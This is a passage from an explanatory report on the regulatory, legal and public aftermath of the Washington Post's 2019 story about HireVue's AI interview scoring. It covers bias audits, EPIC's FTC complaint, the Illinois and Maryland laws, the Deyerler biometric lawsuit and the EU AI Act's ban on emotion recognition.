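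ORCAA concluded that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". It also listed concerns from the people it had consulted, who included HireVue staff, a client, groups representing minority and neurodivergent candidates, and Re:work, the Chicago nonprofit from the Post's story. One concern was accents. HireVue had compared native and non-native English speakers but not yet regional accents, and it was still working with a transcription supplier to find out how accents affected scores.

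Very short answers, such as "I don't know", were another problem. HireVue's software set aside about 5 percent of videos for a person to score because they contained too little to analyze, and minority candidates gave such answers more often. HireVue then let the algorithm score short answers, which closed the gap in how often each group went to a human reviewer but didn't show whether the algorithm scores those answers fairly. ORCAA did not check that HireVue had carried out its promised fixes.

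Bias against disabled people is harder to test for. Employers often don't collect data on disability, and HireVue's standard for a robust comparison was at least 50 people in each group and 400 overall. Few employers will have 50 applicants who stammer, and a result for disabled people as a whole could hide a serious problem for those who do. An autistic reader who commented on Language Log wrote that people often mistake his flat expression and intonation for aloofness. A model trained on employees without autism might make the same mistake, and the four-fifths rule would not reveal it.

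HireVue offered accommodations on request and said some customers let candidates answer in sign language in interviews that the software did not score. This helps candidates who know they need an exemption and are willing to ask for one. As Landers observed, it also means that HireVue avoided claiming its assessments were valid for people with disabilities.

Stark feared a "homogenous" workforce in which each new employee resembles the last. Adverse impact tests are not designed to detect this. A company could hire men and women of every race at equal rates and still choose only people who talk the same way. The risk grows when employers share a model, and Landers reported that HireVue applied its standard interview algorithms across clients. A candidate whom one manager dislikes can try another company, but someone who does badly with a shared algorithm may get the same result at every company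 that uses it.

### What outsiders could check

In 2019, candidates could not see their scores, which Larsen called "not relevant". With her score, Vartuli could at least have known whether the software had marked her down. HireVue's *AI Explainability Statement* (2025) describes a feedback report that can be shared with candidates, but directs anyone who wants to question a hiring decision to the employer.

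The linguist Mark Liberman argued on Language Log, the day the story appeared, that the algorithms probably had no predictive value because they were "secret, undocumented, and unverified." He compared them to physiognomy, the old practice of judging character from facial features, and recalled that Charles Darwin nearly lost his place on the *Beagle* because the captain distrusted the shape of his nose.

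Liberman's argument goes too far. He wrote that, as far as he could tell from HireVue's website, nobody had trained the system on job performance. But Larsen had described that kind of training on the company's blog in 2018, and did so again in the article Liberman was quoting. The comparison with physiognomy is also loose, since HireVue measured movements rather than fixed features such as the shape of a nose. And a method can work even if it is secret. Liberman was right, though, that a buyer had no good reason to assume that HireVue's method worked, and it was up to the company to show that it did.

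Outside audits only partly helped. HireVue had declined one when Harwell asked, then commissioned two within about a year, and Kahn called it a pioneer for doing so. But HireVue supplied the documents for both audits, and the auditors did not see everything. Landers's evidence included two studies, done at a large nonprofit and reviewed by a panel of eminent psychologists, but he did not learn the names of the nonprofit or the psychologists. Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* examined early audits of hiring systems and argued that auditing would not produce accountability without common standards and a regulator to enforce them.

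HireVue said it limited access partly to protect trade secrets. That is a reasonable ground for withholding the formula but a weak one for withholding results, since a competitor could copy almost nothing from a table of correlations. HireVue could have answered its critics in 2019 with the correlations for each type of job, calculated with and without facial data.

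## What followed the report

### Press and public reaction

On 30 October 2019, eight days after the story was published, Harwell was a guest on the national public-radio program On Point. The article was first on the reading list on the program's page, WBUR's *Your AI Interviewer Will See You Now*. The page quotes the Post's list of HireVue users, but Goldman Sachs is not in the quoted list. The Post may therefore have removed the bank before it reissued the story in November, unless WBUR edited the page later.

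Another national program, Here & Now, interviewed Harwell on 4 November. WBUR's *New Technology Uses Artificial Intelligence To Screen Job Applicants* (2019) includes a reply from HireVue, which wrote that it had never used facial recognition or scanning technology "to identify candidates". The Post had not accused it of doing so. HireVue did not mention its software's scoring of facial movements. It also said its customers had increased the diversity of their recruits by more than 55 percent within a year, far above Unilever's 16 percent, but again did not explain whom it had counted.

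Other outlets mostly repeated Harwell's findings. Associations Now's *AI-Powered Hiring Practices Face Regulator Scrutiny* (2019) relied on the Post to describe the product, and MIT Technology Review cited the Post's figures. This coverage made the story much better known but added no evidence, since the figures still came from HireVue's executives.

The publicity did not visibly hurt HireVue's business. The company had hosted nearly 12 million video interviews when Harwell wrote his article, and SHRM put the total at more than 19 million in February 2021. The pandemic, which stopped most face-to-face interviews in 2020, presumably accounts for much of that growth.

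### EPIC's complaint to the FTC

EPIC filed its complaint on 6 November 2019, fifteen days after the story appeared. It asked the FTC to investigate HireVue, stop the automatic scoring of candidates and make the company publish its algorithms and criteria.

The story probably influenced the complaint, though no document shows that it prompted EPIC to file. EPIC wrote in its *Complaint and Request for Investigation, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2019) that the algorithms were secret "even to HireVue itself, in some cases", which closely matches what Harwell had reported. It also put the Post's word "employability" in quotation marks. But EPIC had its own material, including the range of 10 to 30 percent for facial expressions, and was already campaigning for rules on AI.

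Its first argument was deception. Under the FTC Act, a company deceives consumers if it makes a claim to them without a reasonable basis. HireVue told candidates that it did not use facial recognition technology. EPIC answered with the FTC's definition, which covers three kinds of technology:

- software that merely detects the basic geometry of a face;
- software that analyzes that geometry to predict demographic traits, expression or emotion;
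- software that measures a person's unique facial features.

HireVue's product clearly belonged to the second kind. But HireVue's full denial ended with the words "for identity recognition purposes", so the company could say that it had only denied identifying people. EPIC quoted the whole sentence in its complaint but only the first half on its page about the case. The Washington Post's *Rights group files federal complaint against AI-hiring firm HireVue* (2019) reported that the FTC had "ruled" on the term, but the definition came from a staff report, which does not bind companies as a rule would.

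EPIC argued that HireVue's practices were unfair under the FTC Act. A practice is unfair under the Act if it causes consumers substantial injury that they cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. EPIC said candidates lost privacy, because nobody can meaningfully consent to a secret analysis, and lost money, because those whom the software rejected had to look for work elsewhere. It said they could not avoid either injury because they had no chance to opt out. It also argued that the benefits did not outweigh these injuries, since employers had other ways of assessing people and HireVue had shown no legitimate purpose for collecting data on faces and voices.

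The financial injury is the hardest part to prove. Most applicants for any job are rejected, as Larsen had pointed out, so EPIC would have needed to show that the software rejected people who deserved better. EPIC also exaggerated how many people were at risk. It wrote that 700 companies relied on the assessments, but that was the number that had used the video interviews. EPIC was also too harsh in saying that HireVue had shown no legitimate purpose, since a company like Unilever had 250,000 applications to sort. The better point was that sorting them quickly did not require facial data.

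EPIC also argued that HireVue had broken the OECD's AI principles, which the United States had endorsed earlier that year. The OECD is an organization of mostly rich countries, and its principles call for people to be able to understand and challenge decisions that AI makes about them. HireVue fell well short of this in 2019, when candidates could not even see their scores. But the FTC Act lets the commission treat public policy only as supporting evidence, so a breach of the principles could not have won the case on its own.

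The FTC confirmed to Bloomberg Law that it had received the complaint but declined to comment further. It had taken no public action by January 2021, and in August 2026 EPIC's page on the case still listed no order, settlement or other outcome. The commission usually keeps its investigations confidential, so it may have looked into HireVue privately, but it never publicly decided whether the company had deceived or harmed anyone.

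On 3 February 2020, EPIC built on its complaint about employment screening by petitioning the FTC to write rules for the commercial use of AI. The petition also cited EPIC's complaint about the secret scoring of young athletes (EPIC, 2020).

### The laws in Illinois and Maryland

Illinois enacted its Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act before the Post published its story, so the story could not have prompted the law. The legislature passed the act on 29 May 2019, and Governor J.B. Pritzker signed it on 9 August, according to JD Supra, a site that publishes law firms' commentary. Harwell reported the law as one of HireVue's "regulatory snags".

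The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act* took effect on 1 January 2020. It requires employers that want to use AI to analyze recorded interviews to first tell applicants, explain how the AI works and get their consent. According to a summary by Plural Policy (2019), which tracks state bills, an earlier version required employers to disclose an analysis of "facial expressions". A late Senate amendment broadened this to any analysis of the video interview, so the law also covers software that scores only words. The same amendment weakened the law by dropping the requirement that notice and consent be in writing.

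State Representative Jaime Andrade, a co-sponsor, told Harwell that people who refused the assessment might not be considered for the job. The law forbids employers to use AI on applicants who have not consented, but does not require them to offer those applicants another way to be considered. HireVue supported the law, which left its product legal and put the new duties on its customers.

Legislative records link the Post's report to a Maryland bill. Delegate Mark Fisher and six colleagues introduced House Bill 1202 on 7 February 2020, and a House committee heard it on 3 March. The legislature's files contain a copy of Harwell's article printed out on the day of the hearing. The Maryland General Assembly's *Committee Testimony and Witness Signup* lists Fisher as the only witness who filed documents, so he presumably submitted the article. Two other people registered in favor of the bill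 without testifying, and nobody registered against it.

The Maryland Department of Legislative Services' *Fiscal and Policy Note* (2020), an official analysis of the bill, summarized the Post's report as background and named the newspaper among its four sources of information. The House passed the bill 133 to 0 and the Senate 45 to 0, according to the Maryland General Assembly's record. It became law in May without the governor's signature and took effect on 1 October 2020. The article certainly informed the legislature's work, and the timing makes it plausible, though less certain, that it also gave Fisher the idea.

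The law may not reach the software that Harwell described. The Maryland General Assembly's *Labor and Employment* (2020) requires an employer to get an applicant's consent before using a "facial recognition service" to create a "facial template" during an interview. A template is a pattern of facial features that a machine can interpret, which might well describe HireVue's measurements. But the act defines the service as technology used for "recognition or persistent tracking of individuals", and HireVue had always said that it did not identify anyone. A lawyer for applicants could argue that following a face from frame to frame counts as tracking. An employer's lawyer would answer that tracking an individual means following a person from place to place. If the employer's reading is right, legislators who had read an article about facial analysis passed a law that covers only facial recognition.

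The act sets no penalty for violations. An applicant consents by signing a waiver that states their name, the interview date, their agreement to facial recognition and "whether the applicant read the consent waiver". Taken literally, a waiver would be valid even if it stated that the applicant had not read it.

Employers nevertheless learned about the law partly through the Post. The law firm Gordon Feinblatt explained it to clients in *Maryland Passes Consent Requirement for Employment Interview Use of Facial Recognition Services*, which cited the newspaper for the claim that more than 100 employers used "AI-driven systems". Harwell's article gave that number for HireVue's assessments alone.

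### Why HireVue dropped facial analysis

On 12 January 2021 HireVue announced that it had stopped analyzing faces. Its press release (HireVue, 2021) presented this as a sign of leadership in ethical AI, together with the results of the ORCAA audit.

Zuloaga wrote that HireVue dropped facial analysis because software had become much better at analyzing language, so facial data no longer added significant predictive power. Kevin Parker, the chief executive, said in Wired's *Job Screening Service Halts Facial Analysis of Applicants* (2021), "It was adding some value for customers, but it wasn't worth the concern." He acknowledged that public outcry had contributed to the decision.

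The two accounts are compatible, since Zuloaga described how little HireVue would lose by dropping the feature and Parker described the drawbacks of keeping it. But the technical reason seems incomplete by itself, because a company can keep selling a feature that barely improves its predictions as long as customers like it. Bad publicity gave HireVue another reason to drop it. John Davisson, a lawyer at EPIC, told Wired it was surprising that the company would drop "a keystone feature of the product they were marketing".

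Accounts conflict on when HireVue dropped the feature. In a post published on 12 January, Zuloaga dated both the research and the decision to "early" or "earlier this year", which would have left less than two weeks for both. SHRM reported that the company discontinued the feature in March 2020, which is more believable. The post may have been drafted before the new year.

If HireVue made the decision in March 2020, it did so about five months after the Post's story and four months after EPIC's complaint. The story is therefore a plausible cause, but so are the complaint, AI Now's call for a ban in December 2019 and the wider debate about facial recognition. Parker named none of them, and told SHRM that there was public concern about "everything related to AI". EPIC (2021) headlined its response "HireVue, Facing FTC Complaint From EPIC, Halts Use of Facial Recognition", which suggests that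 the complaint led to the halt but shows only that it came first.

HireVue announced the decision ten months after making it, which somewhat supports the technical explanation. A company that had dropped the feature mainly to calm its critics would normally have told them sooner. But HireVue may have been waiting for the audit so that it could publish both together.

It is also unclear whether the change applied to every customer at once. Zuloaga wrote that HireVue had removed visual analysis from its "new assessment models" and would not use it "going forward". HireVue had thousands of custom models by then, and Zuloaga gave no date for replacing the existing ones. Some employers could have kept scoring faces after March 2020 with models they already had. Engler (2021), the Brookings researcher, was right to say only that HireVue "seemed to declare" it had stopped.

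HireVue still analyzed voices in 2021. Zuloaga told SHRM that pauses and tone were small factors in the scoring and that the company was reviewing them for bias. Parker said HireVue did not analyze accent or diction and mainly assessed the content of answers. Engler told Wired that inferring job performance from an interview was far-fetched whether the software used video, audio or text. On that view, the main problem remained after HireVue dropped facial analysis.

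The company has since dropped tone of voice as well. HireVue says on its current page, *Better hiring science means better hiring results*, that it scores only the transcript of a video assessment and ignores facial expressions, body language, appearance, background and tone. It also says candidates can opt out. The company has also automated another part of the process with an "AI Interviewer", which uses one software agent to hold the conversation and another to score it.

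### Deyerler v. HireVue

Kristen Deyerler used Harwell's reporting as evidence in an Illinois lawsuit against HireVue. She had interviewed through HireVue in about September 2019 for a job with Varsity Tutors. On 27 January 2022 she sued under the state's Biometric Information Privacy Act, a 2008 law that requires companies to get written consent before collecting fingerprints, voiceprints or scans of face geometry. Unlike the video interview law, it lets individuals sue, for $1,000 per negligent violation or $5,000 per reckless or intentional one. Deyerler wanted to represent thousands of applicants, so HireVue could have owed millions of dollars.

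In the complaint in *Deyerler v. HireVue Inc* (2022), Deyerler's lawyers, David Gerbie, Timothy Kingsbury and Andrew Heldut, cited the Post for the claim that facial expressions could make up 29 percent of a candidate's score. The claim was useful to them because a company that scores expressions has to measure faces. They also cited a HireVue white paper, and could probably have brought the case without the Post.

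The case moved to federal court, and five more plaintiffs joined. HireVue argued that it had collected no visual data in nine of the ten interviews at issue, according to Bloomberg Law's *HireVue Attempts to Escape Biometrics Suit Over AI Interviews* (2022). A former HireVue executive declared that only one of the six plaintiffs, Max Ellithorpe, had taken an automated assessment. If that is true, the software never scored Deyerler's face, and she made the same mistake about HireVue's two products that the Post made about Goldman Sachs.

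On 26 February 2024, Judge Jeremy Daniel of the US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois ruled on HireVue's first attempt to have *Deyerler v. HireVue, Inc* (2024) dismissed. He threw out the claim that HireVue had illegally profited from biometric data, because selling software is different from selling the data itself. He allowed the claims about consent, disclosure to third parties and the lack of a public policy on keeping data to proceed. At that stage a judge must assume that the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so the ruling did not establish that HireVue had scanned anyone's face.

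HireVue had also argued that the video interview law, as the more specific of the two, displaced the biometric law. This argument favored HireVue because the video interview law, which it had publicly supported, gives applicants no right to sue. Daniel rejected the argument because an employer or vendor can obey both laws at once.

The plaintiffs filed a second amended complaint, and in late 2025 Daniel refused to dismiss that too. Two months later, on 20 January 2026, the remaining three plaintiffs and HireVue jointly filed to end the case, according to Bloomberg Law's *Job Seekers Drop HireVue Lawsuit Over Biometric Data Collection* (2026). The parties may have settled or the plaintiffs may have given up, but the court never decided whether HireVue had broken the law.

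### Later disputes and the European ban

In March 2025, the American Civil Liberties Union and other groups filed a complaint concerning HireVue with Colorado's civil rights agency and the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. The complaint had no documented connection to the Post's story. Public Justice (2025), one of the groups, described the complainant, D.K., as an Indigenous and Deaf woman whom the software company Intuit had denied a promotion. The groups alleged that HireVue's technology worked worse for deaf and nonwhite speakers because speech recognition often misunderstands them.

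According to HR Dive, D.K. had asked for captions written by a person and Intuit refused. Public Justice's *D.K. v. Intuit/Hirevue* says that many of the questions had no subtitles, and that Intuit later sent her feedback that included advice to "practice active listening".

Jeremy Friedman, by then HireVue's chief executive, replied that the complaint was "entirely without merit" because Intuit had not used an AI-based assessment. Intuit also denied the allegations and said it gave all candidates reasonable accommodations. If Friedman is right, an algorithm could not have marked D.K. down for her speech, but that leaves the charge about captions, which a deaf candidate would need even if only people watched the recording.

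The European Union's AI Act goes further than any of the American laws. Since 2 February 2025 it has banned systems that infer people's emotions at work from biometric data such as the face or voice, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's guidelines extend this to job candidates. The ban also has no documented link to Harwell's story. HireVue's present scoring should fall outside it, since a transcript is not biometric data. The 2019 version would probably have violated the ban wherever it judged how excited a candidate seemed. A model that linked smiles directly to sales might have been allowed, because the act distinguishes between detecting a smile and inferring the emotion behind it.
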